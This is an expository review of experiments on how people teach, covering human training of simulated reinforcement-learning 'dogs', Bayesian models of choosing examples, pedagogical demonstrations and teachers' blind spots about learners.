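The conference paper analyses 305 people, who trained 915 dogs. The preprint analyses 749 of the 791 people recruited. The preprint also includes a second action-signaling learner, which averages all the feedback it has received for an action. It compares people who had a live preview, in which the brain scanner showed a reward's effect while they were still moving the slider, with people who saw the effect only after giving the reward. The table shows the percentage of dogs that people trained successfully.

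| Learner | Conference paper | Preprint, live preview | Preprint, no preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 56.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| Action-signaling | 35.4 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Action-signaling, averaging version | not included | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 24.6 |

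All the Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9. People managed to train a Q-learner more often when it had a lower discount factor, which means it gave less weight to future rewards. They trained the one with the lowest discount factor about twice as often as the one with the highest. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. In the conference paper, only three differences between learners were statistically significant. A discount factor of 0 did better than 0.9 and better than action-signaling, and 0.1 did better than 0.9.

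The first two columns are not independent evidence. The preprint's live-preview groups for the conference paper's five learners also total 305 people, and the differences between the columns are consistent with a change in what counts as success. The preprint excludes the 203 of 2,247 dogs that people trained in fewer than 11 steps. For dogs with a discount factor of 0, the conference paper's 56.1 per cent is 96 out of 171. Removing 17 quick successes leaves 79 out of 154, the preprint's 51.3 per cent. The third column comes from different people, but it shows the learners in the same order.

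Quick successes were a reasonable concern because a trainer can succeed by luck. A trainer who misunderstands the task might reward every step to the right and punish every step to the left. An undecided dog may happen to go left from each of the first three tiles, and the trainer's feedback will then teach it the correct plan for each one. This happens with one dog in eight, whichever kind it is, and finishes the training in four steps. The preprint's rule excludes these lucky successes, but it also excludes some skilful training, because 11 steps is only the average for the best strategy found.

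Even with the easiest dog, people failed about half the time. When they succeeded, they took 17 to 19 steps on average in the conference paper and 21 to 25 in the preprint. In the conference paper, success took about the same number of steps with every dog, so the type of learner mainly affected whether people succeeded.

The live preview did not detectably raise the success rate. It shortened successful training by 1.2 to 3.7 steps for five of the six learners and slightly lengthened it for the averaging learner. Both groups had the brain scanner and could watch the dog's values change after every response, although Chuang and colleagues describe the comparison as one between seeing and not seeing inside the learner. The result therefore shows that a preview adds little to a display of the dog's current state, but not how well people would do without a display.

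### How fast a learner changes its mind

The conference paper varied the discount factor but not the learning rate, on the grounds that the learning rate does not affect teaching. Chuang and colleagues prove this for action-signaling learners. If such a learner starts undecided, its belief in each action is always proportional to e^(κ × the total feedback for that action), where κ is the learning rate. A larger κ makes the learner more confident, but it multiplies every total by the same amount, so the same action still has the highest total and the learner's plan does not change.

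The conference paper then remarks that Q-learning behaves similarly, without giving a proof. A short example shows that it doesn't. Suppose a dog with a discount factor of 0 values every action at 0. The trainer rewards a step left with +1, changes their mind, and punishes the next step left from the same tile with −0.6. If the learning rate is 0.9, the value of stepping left goes to 0.9 and then to

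0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.45

If the learning rate is 0.1, it goes to 0.1 and then to

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.03

Stepping right is still worth 0, so the first dog now plans to go right, while the second, after the same feedback, still plans to go left. The action-signaling learners respond like the second dog. One adds up the feedback and gets +0.4, and the other averages it and gets +0.2.

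| Learner | Score for "left" after +1 | After −0.6 | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0, learning rate 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.45 | right |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0, learning rate 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | left |
| Action-signaling (total feedback) | 1 | 0.4 | left |
| Action-signaling, averaging version | 1 | 0.2 | left |

This difference matters in the garden task because the trainer has to reverse earlier lessons. If the trainer has lured a dog left from the same tile three times with rewards of +1, a single punishment of −0.2 will break the habit in a dog with a learning rate of 0.9. The two action-signaling dogs need more than three punishments of −1 before they prefer to go right, unless a squirrel sends them right and the trainer can reward that. Each punishment also uses up steps, because the dog has to return to the tile before the trainer can correct it again.

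In the preprint, real people trained an averaging learner, which updates like a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that shrinks with each new piece of feedback about an action, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. They succeeded only about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent for the easiest dog, which also had a discount factor of 0 but kept its learning rate at 0.9. This comparison isolates the learning rate better than any other in the study, and the effect is about as large as that of changing the discount factor from 0 to 0.9.

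The preprint therefore concludes that people teach best when the learner has a small discount factor and a large learning rate. The evidence about the learning rate is thin, because it comes from a single learner whose rate shrinks over time, and nobody trained a Q-learner with a steady rate of, say, 0.1. But the claim that a large rate helps is consistent with the arithmetic, unlike the conference paper's remark.

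A high learning rate makes a learner easy to correct but also easy to mislead. Suppose a trainer has rewarded the correct step ten times with +1 and then gives it −0.2 by mistake. The dog with a learning rate of 0.9 now values the step at about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.08 and abandons it, while the averaging dog still values it at 0.89. Whether a high rate helps depends on how often the teacher needs to change the lesson compared with how often the teacher makes mistakes.

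### Do people expect learners to be short-sighted?

Chuang and colleagues infer from their results that people expect learners to be short-sighted. The conference paper relies on the theorem to attribute the differences in people's success entirely to the gap between the learner they imagined and the learner they actually taught. But two learners can be equally easy for an ideal teacher to teach while one of them tolerates an ordinary teacher's mistakes much better.

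The limits of the slider show how. Consider a far-sighted dog, with a discount factor and a learning rate of 0.9. The trainer lures it to the far end with a reward of +1 for each step left, so that it values going left from the second tile at 0.9. It then steps right from the first tile, as it should, and the trainer gives it +1 again. Because this step leads to a tile that the dog already values, its value rises to

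0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.63

The dog is now on the second tile and goes left out of habit. The trainer gives it the strongest punishment available, −1, and the new value of that step is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1.63) ≈ 0.51

The dog still prefers going left, because the punished step takes it to a tile where it expects a good reward. If the trainer keeps giving +1 for each step right from the first tile and −1 for each step left from the second, the dog needs five punishments before it changes its plan for the second tile. A single punishment of −1.6 would have changed the plan, but the slider only goes down to −1. For the short-sighted dog, the first punishment would have lowered the value from 0.9 to −0.81.

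The trainer in this example judged the steps correctly but gave rewards that were too large at the start. With rewards of 0.1 instead of 1, the far-sighted dog would have made the same moves, and one punishment of −1 would easily have outweighed everything it had learned. This works for any Q-learner that starts with all its values at zero, because dividing every reward by the same number divides every value by that number too and leaves the learner's preferences unchanged. An ideal teacher who plans ahead can therefore scale the rewards of the best strategy to fit the slider. But a person who starts with enthusiastic praise cannot then punish a far-sighted dog strongly enough to correct it quickly, and may need a large share of the 40 steps to undo the effect of the praise. Limited rewards are a more serious obstacle for learners that start with strong preferences or for teachers who cannot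 punish, and Zhang and colleagues leave those cases open.

So people could do worse with far-sighted dogs even if they had no expectation about how dogs learn. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that people may teach best when they can predict the learner. A short-sighted dog with a high learning rate roughly follows the latest feedback. To predict a far-sighted dog, the trainer has to keep track of how value spreads from tile to tile. A trainer might understand that the dog cares about the future and still be unable to do that in their head.

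Results with the live preview suggest that people failed with far-sighted dogs mainly because they had to plan several steps ahead, rather than because they wrongly assumed that a punishment would discourage the step. The preview showed the step's new value before people committed to the punishment, so it should have corrected that assumption, but it didn't help them plan. It should have helped most with the far-sighted dogs, whose responses were the most surprising. But people trained 21.9 per cent of the dogs with a discount factor of 0.9 when they had the preview and 24.6 per cent when they didn't. The experiment can't rule out that people ignored the preview.

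The averaging learner is another problem for the conclusion that people simply expect learners to ignore the future. It does ignore the future, yet people did about as badly with it as with the dog that looked furthest ahead. Expectations could explain this only if people also expect learners to forget old feedback quickly. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for both results is that people do well when one response is enough to correct an earlier one.

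*Grounding Insight* reports that observers often assume a reinforcement learner is less capable than it is, which fits the idea that people underestimate how far it looks ahead. But Knox and Stone (2014) found that people could successfully train far-sighted learners when the task continued indefinitely instead of ending at a goal. So even if people expect a learner to be short-sighted, they can sometimes teach a far-sighted one.

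### Why action-signaling learners did worse here

The results seem to contradict those of Ho and colleagues, whose participants reliably taught the whole task only to action-signaling learners. In the four-tile garden, people trained the action-signaling dog significantly less often than the most short-sighted Q-learner. Chuang and colleagues note that the tasks and participants differed, and leave it to future work to find out which difference mattered.

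The learners themselves are an unlikely explanation, because the dog in the four-tile garden follows in effect the same rule as the path-following dog that started out treating all policies as equally likely. Feedback of f multiplies the odds that an action is correct by e^(2f) in Ho and colleagues' formula and by e^(κf) in Chuang and colleagues' formula, and the value of κ doesn't affect what the learner plans to do.

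Part of the contradiction arises because the experiments compared different learners. Ho and colleagues compared action-signaling learners with reward-maximizers that looked ahead, but not with a short-sighted one. Where the two studies make roughly the same comparison, their results differ in the same direction. In the conference paper, people trained 35 per cent of the action-signaling dogs and 28 per cent of the dogs with a discount factor of 0.9. The preprint shows a similar gap with and without the preview. The difference in the conference paper is too small to be statistically reliable, but it gives no reason to doubt the earlier result.

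The rest probably comes from the need to reverse earlier lessons. On the path, the correct steps stayed the same from the first day to the last, so a learner that adds up all its feedback becomes more certain of the right answer, and the teacher's occasional mistakes do little harm. In the garden, the trainer has to praise steps to the left and later punish them, and a learner with a long memory holds on to the first lesson. Chuang and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their action-signaling dog was harder to train than the short-sighted one.

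This explanation leads to predictions that neither study tested. On the path, a short-sighted Q-learner with a high learning rate should be about as easy to train as an action-signaling learner, because it would not pursue loops and people would not need to reverse what they had taught it. In the garden, an action-signaling learner that gradually forgot old feedback should do much better than the one that remembered everything. The ranking of other learners may also depend on the task. Chuang and colleagues think it plausible that model-based learners, which have a map of their surroundings, would be easier to train in the garden, although people struggled to train them on the path.

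The garden results also don't show that people had stopped using feedback as a message. Five years after the conference paper, Hilpert and colleagues still wrote that people often teach by communicating what they want. A trainer who rewards the dog for walking away from the door may mean "come over here first", and later mean "now go home". A person would probably understand these as two successive instructions. The action-signaling formula assumes that the teacher has a single target policy in mind throughout, so the dog treats the first instruction as evidence against the second. Its success rate may therefore be low because it can understand only simple messages.

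## Choosing examples and demonstrations

Rewards and punishments respond to what a learner has already done. A teacher can also choose what the learner sees, by picking examples or demonstrating a task. If an expert takes one mushroom from a basket and tells a beginner that it is safe to eat, the beginner will probably be wary of the rest, because they assume an expert who knew the others were safe would have said so.

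The beginner can reason this way only if the expert chose the mushroom to teach them something, and the expert can't count on that reasoning unless the beginner knows this was why they chose it. Shafto and colleagues built a mathematical model of these two expectations, and later researchers treat it as the standard account of teaching by example.

### How teacher and learner allow for each other

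The model has two equations. Write P_teacher(d | h) for the probability that the teacher shows example d when hypothesis h is true, and P_learner(h | d) for how strongly the learner believes h after seeing d. Then

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

In the top equation, the teacher favours examples that raise the learner's belief in the right answer. The bottom equation is Bayes' rule, with the way the teacher chooses examples as the likelihood. The number α sets how strictly the teacher sticks to the best example. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the truth, and as α grows the teacher picks the best one more often. Always picking the best is risky unless the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks, so Shafto and colleagues prefer a rule that sometimes picks other examples. They set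 α to 1 for all their predictions and did not tune it to their data.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, such as a learner who assumes the teacher chooses examples at random. Suppose either only mushroom A is edible or both A and B are, and the learner considers these equally likely. The teacher points to one edible mushroom. If only A is edible, the teacher has to point to A. If both are, a random choice lands on A half the time. A learner who sees the teacher point to A and assumes the choice was random therefore gives "only A" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

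Suppose a teacher knows this and wants to teach that both are edible. Pointing to A would lead the learner to give the truth a probability of 1/3. Pointing to B would make the learner certain, because B is edible only if both are. With α = 1, the teacher chooses in proportion to these probabilities and points to B with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If both were edible, the teacher would therefore point to A only a quarter of the time. A learner who expects such teaching and sees A takes this into account and gives "only A" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

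The teacher can then allow for this more suspicious learner, the learner can allow for that teacher, and so on.

| Rounds of reasoning | Teacher shows B when both are edible | Learner's belief in "only A" after seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random examples) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

In the limit, the teacher always shows B when both are edible, and a learner who is shown A infers that only A is edible. Neither then has a reason to change, so the two strategies satisfy both equations. Shafto and colleagues use these limiting strategies as their prediction.

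For some problems, the equations have several solutions. If two examples both fit two concepts, a teacher and learner could use either example to stand for either concept, like a code, and the equations do not determine which code they use. Starting from random examples leads to a single solution, which in this case is that the teacher's choices stay random.

Few people could do this calculation in their heads, but the model describes only where the reasoning should end up, and people may get there by a shortcut. In the mushroom example, each extra round of reasoning only strengthens the preference for B, so it would be hard to tell from a teacher's choices how many rounds the teacher had used.

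### Rectangles, lines and hidden causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with three teaching games. In one, 18 students saw a rectangle on a square board and picked two points to help a learner guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. Every point inside the rectangle is an equally true example, but a pair in opposite corners rules out the most alternatives. Outside the rectangle, the best points are those close to its edge. The students favoured these points. After an adjustment for area, corners accounted for 87 per cent of the points inside, and the band nearest the edge accounted for 97 per cent of the points outside.

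Such choices can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The rectangle's teaching dimension is six, because a learner who infers nothing from how the examples were chosen needs a point just outside each side and two in opposite corners to be certain. A learner who trusts the teacher to choose well can make a good guess from two.

The 18 teachers then guessed rectangles from points that a teacher had supposedly chosen, as did 26 students who had not taught. Given two points inside the rectangle, both groups tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. Another 29 students, who had no teacher, picked two points themselves and found out whether these were inside. They showed no preference for corners. These students knew that nobody had chosen the points to help them, but they had also chosen the points themselves, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects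 of these two differences.

A game with lines avoided this problem. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each showing a line, and picked three to teach someone how the lengths varied. Most of the lines were of medium length, so three random cards would usually show mainly medium lines. The model predicts that teachers will pick one short, one medium and one long line, and nearly half the students did exactly that. Another 84 people then saw three cards, picked either by a teacher or at random, and rated how likely various new lines were to belong to the same category. Whichever cards they saw, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had picked them and others that they were random.

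People who believed a teacher had picked the cards generalized less broadly whether or not one had, so the cards themselves cannot explain the difference. This makes sense if they expected a teacher to show the extremes, since lines far outside the range shown would then be unlikely to belong.

In the game about causes, 86 students learned about sets of three variables with invented names. Switching on a variable usually switched on whatever it caused. Thirty students saw the causal arrows and chose two switches to flip for a learner who could not see them. They taught three structures: two causes with a shared effect, a chain, and one cause with two effects. The proportions of people who chose each pair correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97.

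No two flips of a switch can fully identify a structure in which one cause has two effects. The teacher in the model prefers to flip the cause twice. Everything will probably come on both times, but the same would happen in a chain that began with that variable. A learner who thinks about the teacher can still rule out the chain, because someone teaching a chain would have flipped its first and second variables. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the flips favoured the shared cause, and did so more than learners who thought they were watching someone explore. Among learners who had not taught first, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

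The model also predicts what students will conclude from lessons in which something unexpected happens, such as a cause that works once and then fails. Only the students who had already taught drew those conclusions. Something similar happened with one type of lesson in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would use, so they don't need to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch. If so, people without teaching experience may learn less from a well-chosen example than the teacher expects.

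Teaching can also make learners explore less. Shafto and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher's demonstration than after the same demonstration by someone who did not know the answer. Like the beginner with the mushroom, the children apparently assumed that the teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

Learners may also expect teachers to choose certain subjects, and the model treats this expectation as part of the prior. In *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*, Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010) asked 24 students to compare pairs of people who were either teaching or just talking about an enzyme found in certain animals. Students preferred teachers whose enzyme occurred in a wider range of animals, but preferred to talk to people whose enzyme occurred in a narrower range. The average preferences were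 only about 0.6 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the statistical test treated 408 ratings from 12 people as independent. However, the preference for teachers with the wider-ranging enzyme grew with the difference in range, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Outside such games, teachers have to guess what sort of answer the learner is looking for, and they can guess wrong. Even when they guess right, small changes in what they assume about the learner can lead them to choose very different examples.

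### Why people start with clear cases

The rectangle teachers put their outside points right next to the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu found nearly the opposite in *How Do Humans Teach*, where they asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants laid out photographs along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed the robot as few photographs as they thought it needed. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing.

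If the robot had been looking for a cut-off along the ruler, two cards would have been enough, one on each side of the boundary, but the average lesson took about eight. Nobody started at the boundary; 20 people started with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. Khan and colleagues classified 14 people as using an "extreme" strategy, which starts with clear cases of both kinds and moves towards the boundary. Another 14 mostly worked along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects.

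Starting with clear cases makes sense if the teacher assumes a larger hypothesis space. Objects differ in many ways besides graspability, and the learner might be paying attention to any of them. Khan and colleagues imagine that each object has d features, each with a score from 0 to 1. Only one feature matters, and its cut-off is 1/2. The learner picks at random among all the single-feature cut-offs that fit the examples so far. The teacher shows a positive example that scores a on the relevant feature and a negative one that scores 1 − a. The learner's expected error rate is then

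[2(a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(2a − 1 + c)]

where c is the sum of the differences between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. A cut-off on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time. Moving the two examples apart lets in some less accurate cut-offs on the relevant feature, but it also makes the learner more likely to pick that feature at all.

With nine irrelevant features, c averages 3. Two examples right at the boundary then give the learner an error rate of 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while two at the extremes give about 44 per cent. With no irrelevant features, the boundary examples teach the concept perfectly and the extreme ones give an error rate of 25 per cent.

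As more examples come in, most irrelevant features stop fitting the labels, so the teacher can choose examples closer to the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, the best positive example scores roughly 0.94 in the first pair, 0.82 in the second and 0.70 in the third. People who used the extreme strategy did something similar, but this does not explain why others worked along the ruler.

A simpler explanation is that teachers avoid borderline objects because a learner could easily misjudge them. Most participants said they wanted to start with clear examples. Shafto and colleagues found that their model avoids examples near the boundary if the learner sometimes misperceives what they are shown. With that change, it roughly reproduced people's choices in an older experiment, where they taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart. In the rectangle game, the computer marked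 every point for the learner, so teachers had no reason to avoid the edge.

Khan and colleagues propose testing their explanation with objects that have no irrelevant features. They predict that people will then start at the boundary. The test would separate the two explanations only if the boundary were also hard to judge. The rectangle game has no irrelevant features and a clear boundary, so both explanations fit it.

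### Examples that are simpler than they need to be

People can also make their examples easier to understand than the standard model would make them. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach an apprentice which patterns of beads sold well in 18 imaginary villages. Each village liked three patterns, or motifs, of two or three beads in two colours. The teacher had to include all three in one ten-bead necklace, and the apprentice would see only the necklace.

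Most necklaces fit many possible sets of motifs. For example, if the two colours are written as 0 and 1 and the true motifs are 000, 11 and 001, Ham and colleagues count 46 wrong sets that fit the necklace 0001100011 but only 13 that fit 0000000111. The standard model therefore favours the second necklace, which also looks simpler. The model has no built-in preference for simplicity, but simple necklaces tend to contain fewer misleading patterns.

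Human teachers' necklaces were even simpler than the model's. Ham and colleagues measured a necklace's complexity by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, the model's necklaces were simpler than random valid ones, but the model accounted for a bit less than half of the difference between people's necklaces and random ones.

People seem to have expected the apprentice to read from left to right. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, the standard model favoured 1000000101, but people were more likely to make 0010010100, which spells out the three motifs in order before adding two spare beads. A model that combined the standard reasoning with this assumption about reading direction fitted people's choices best, and neither part did as well alone. The idea that people find simple necklaces easier to make, or prettier, explains their choices less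 well. A model that chose necklaces purely for simplicity fitted worse than the standard model, and adding a preference for simplicity to the standard model did not fully close the gap between its predictions and people's choices.

The assumption seems to have helped real learners. Another 295 people each saw a mixture of necklaces from human teachers, the standard model and random sampling, without knowing which was which. They recovered the most motifs from the human necklaces and the fewest from the random ones. When they made new necklaces, only the human examples gave them a clear advantage over random ones.

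Still, learners recovered only about one motif in three on average, slightly worse than a simulated learner that assumed the necklaces were random. In almost a third of trials, learners named motifs that did not appear in the necklace. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teachers choose helpful examples, but little evidence that learners took into account that somebody had chosen them.

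### When the best lesson is false

The standard model never shows a learner anything untrue. Yet schools teach Newton's mechanics before relativity, and teachers often simplify a subject to the point where what they say is wrong. Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, explain this by giving the learner a limited capacity to change its mind. Their teacher minimizes

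λ × (expected cost of the learner's mistakes) + (effort of changing the learner's beliefs)

The weight λ is small when the learner has little capacity. Effort depends on how far the lesson moves the learner from its prior, which Ham and colleagues measure with mutual information.

In one example, the true geometry may be Euclidean (flat space), Riemannian (space curved like the surface of a ball) or a general geometry that allows any curvature. The teacher can state that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, to more, or to less. Only the first statement fits Euclidean geometry and only the second fits Riemannian geometry, while general geometry allows all three.

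Some mistakes carry a larger penalty than others. If space is flat, the penalty for believing anything else is 2. If space is curved like a ball, the penalty is 0.5 for believing it is flat and 2 for believing in the general geometry. If the general geometry is right, the penalty is 0.5 for believing space is flat and 0.6 for believing it is curved like a ball.

When λ is low, the best teacher says "180 degrees" whatever the truth is. Suppose the teacher must make the same statement in every case, to a learner who takes it at face value. By the Bayesian calculation used for the mushrooms, a learner who hears "180 degrees" gives flat space a probability of 3/4 and general geometry 1/4. The learner's average loss over the three possible truths is then about 0.58, compared with 0.98 for "more than 180" and 1.33 for "less than 180". So "180 degrees" is the best single statement, even though it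 is false on the surface of a ball.

As the learner's capacity grows, the teacher starts to say "more than 180" when space is not flat, and eventually makes only true statements. For the teacher to say anything false, the standard model needs two changes. Some mistakes must count as worse than others, and the teacher must be free to choose how often to use each statement instead of following frequencies fixed in advance. When Ham and colleagues made only one of these changes, the teacher never said anything false.

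In the line-fitting example, a false point led the learner to exactly the right slope. The geometry student instead ends up with a wrong belief, though it carries a small penalty and is easy to acquire. The conclusion also depends heavily on the penalties, which Ham and colleagues set by hand so that oversimplifying counts as a smaller error than overgeneralizing. They have only simulated such teachers, so it is still unknown whether human teachers simplify for this reason.

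A teacher who says "180 degrees" whatever the truth is gives no information to a learner who knows about this habit, so that learner should keep its prior beliefs. A false lesson of this kind can therefore help only a learner who takes it more or less literally, unlike the suspicious learner in the mushroom example.

### Demonstrating a task for someone else

A demonstration is an example made of actions, and the teacher often has to complete a task while giving it. For example, a person cooking chicken washes their hands after handling the raw meat, but if they are showing a child how to cook, they might wash them slowly and in full view so that the child notices that raw meat is a hazard. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, tested whether people change their behaviour in this way when someone will learn from it.

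In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid that had three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know the right goal did after seeing their moves. People with a partner tended to take routes that pointed away from the other goals early on, even though any route would have revealed the goal once they entered it. For two of the goals, they took such routes in about 1.8 out of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach the goal.

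In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and participants knew which were which. People just doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it to a learner went out of their way to visit different safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used plain white tiles, and sometimes walked back and forth across them. On average, they returned to a tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task.

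The 2016 model treated a whole route as an example and chose it by the same rule as the mushroom teacher. It did not weigh how good the route was for the task itself. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, added this with a formula for the value of each step:

reward for showing = task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the true task after the step − its belief before the step)

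The number κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. At κ = 0, the demonstrator acts just as they would if they were only doing the task. To predict the observer's beliefs, the demonstrator imagines an observer who thinks they are watching an ordinary attempt at the task.

Suppose the observer thinks orange tiles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Someone just doing the task would step on a nearby orange tile half the time if it were safe, and one time in ten if it were dangerous. Seeing one such step raises the observer's belief that orange is safe from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. A second step raises it to 0.96, and a third to 0.99. If κ is 10, these steps are worth about 3.3, 1.3 and 0.3 to the demonstrator. If the time and effort of each detour subtract 1 from that value, the demonstrator should step on orange twice and then move on.

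So the formula can explain both why people repeat themselves and why they stop. It cannot produce the endless loops that the reward-maximizing dogs got stuck in, because the demonstrator is rewarded only for changing the observer's belief. These rewards total at most κ, however long the demonstration lasts.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to the coloured-tile data. When people were showing the task, it explained their routes significantly better than a model without communication for seven of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, compared with only one of the eight when people were just doing the task. But detours over safe tiles didn't lower people's scores, and the two groups won about the same number of points overall. The experiment shows that people will take a longer route for a learner when they lose almost nothing by it, but gives little evidence of how much they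 would give up.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later developed this into a more general theory in which people plan for how their actions will affect both the world and an observer's beliefs. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, but he also wants the shoes tied. An observer can be literal and assume that he is only tying shoes, or consider that he may have slowed down and exaggerated the loops for her benefit. As with mushrooms, the father and the observer could go on reasoning about each other forever, but Ho and colleagues argue that a few rounds are enough to predict what people do.

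The 2018 study played all 464 recorded routes across the coloured tiles to new people, who judged which colours were safe. For each route, some observers read that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours, and others did not. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really had been trying to show the colours. Telling observers that the route was a lesson multiplied the odds by only 1.14, although it raised their confidence about as much as a real lesson did. In this task, most of the improvement came from what the demonstrator did, and a learner could benefit without knowing that anyone was teaching.

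In the 2016 study, Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what rewards someone is pursuing from how they behave. The algorithm learned the values of the tiles better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it, even though it assumed that everyone was doing the task as well as they could, with no thought for an observer. Whether a robot would learn even more if it allowed for the teacher's intentions depends on how reliably people teach in the way it expects.

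## What teachers get wrong about learners

People taught well in the rectangle game, where everyone knew what kind of answer the learner was looking for. Outside such games, a learner may be considering ideas that never occurred to the teacher, and a lesson that seems complete to the teacher can fail to address them. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) looked for this mistake in a task hard enough for teachers to fail but simple enough to analyse.

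### A machine with five blocks

Twenty online participants learned how a toy machine worked. It came with five blocks, A to E, and lit up whenever B and E were both on top, whatever else was there. The participants then made between 3 and 20 examples, about eight on average, for learners who knew nothing about the machine. All rated their confidence that a learner would get the rule at least 5 out of 7.

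Ten new people saw each teacher's examples, predicted whether the machine would light up for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks, and explained the rule in their own words. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6 per cent of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign that these learners had partly learned the rule. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so someone who answered "off" every time would have scored 74 per cent.

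In their explanations, 104 of the 200 learners described the rule correctly, and 42 understood that a combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one. Another 45 were looking for the wrong kind of rule. Some thought, for example, that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word.

A teacher can easily leave this sort of gap in a lesson. Suppose a teacher thinks the learner is wondering which block, or which pair of blocks, lights up the machine. The teacher shows that B and E together light it up, but neither does alone. These three examples rule out every single block and every other pair, as well as rules such as "either B or E". But they also fit the rule that any two blocks will do, and a learner who suspects this would get 18 of the 31 combinations wrong. The teacher could have ruled it out with one more example, showing that A and C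 together don't light the machine.

Aboody and colleagues tested whether their teachers had chosen poor examples or had imagined the wrong learner. They gave the examples to a simulated learner, based on the Bayesian teaching equations, and varied which rules it considered. Poor examples should fail even when the learner considers few rules, while good examples meant for a learner who considers few rules should fail only when the learner considers more.

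When the simulated learner considered only rules that used "and" or "or" but never both, the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers made it more than 95 per cent sure of the right rule. When it also considered mixed rules, such as "B together with either C or E", only five teachers' examples were enough. It never rated a wrong rule above the right one, but too many other rules still fitted the examples. Most teachers had therefore chosen informative examples, but too few for a learner that considers more kinds of rules.

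In a second experiment, 200 new people saw the same examples, but first they saw how two other machines worked. One needed a particular block out of three, and the other needed three particular blocks out of six. The share of people who explained the target machine correctly rose from 52 to 75 per cent, and the average score on the 31 combinations rose from about 85 to 92 per cent.

Nearly all of the improvement came from learners no longer looking for the wrong kind of rule. Explanations that proposed the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7, while the number of people who named the wrong combination of blocks hardly changed, from 42 to 39. This is good evidence that the original lessons had failed to address ideas such as spacing and spelling. But the simulated learner never considered those ideas, so its failures suggest that teachers also overlooked more complicated rules about blocks.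 The second experiment does little to confirm this. Seeing two other machines may also have helped people by making the task more familiar.

The researchers did not ask the teachers in either experiment what they thought learners would consider. Some teachers may have thought of spacing but had no way to address it. Aboody and colleagues acknowledge that the online format may have ruled out some useful examples.

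Choosing examples is much easier when the teacher knows what the learner wrongly believes. Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, describe an earlier experiment with a toy that worked when someone put a red block on it. One learner thought square blocks made it work, and another thought round ones did. Even preschool children could choose the right evidence for each learner, such as a red block that wasn't square for the learner who thought the block had to be square.

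Aboody and colleagues connect their results to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in imagining not knowing something they know. They suggest that teachers might picture a beginner by remembering the ideas they once considered themselves. If so, people who learned something recently should teach it best. The teachers in their study had no such memories, because the experimenters had told them the rule. People who had worked out the rule for themselves might have thought of more of the wrong answers.

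### Working out what a learner is missing

The network task in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* removes this difficulty. The instructions tell teachers that the learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best path it knows. Teachers only have to infer which connections the learner is missing, without imagining what kinds of beliefs it might have.

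A teacher who reasons fully about the learner values each connection x as follows:

value of revealing x = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

K is a set of connections that the learner might know, and P(K | path) is the probability that it knows exactly those connections, given the path it took. V(K) is the number of points on the best path available to a learner that knows K. The sum runs over every possible K.

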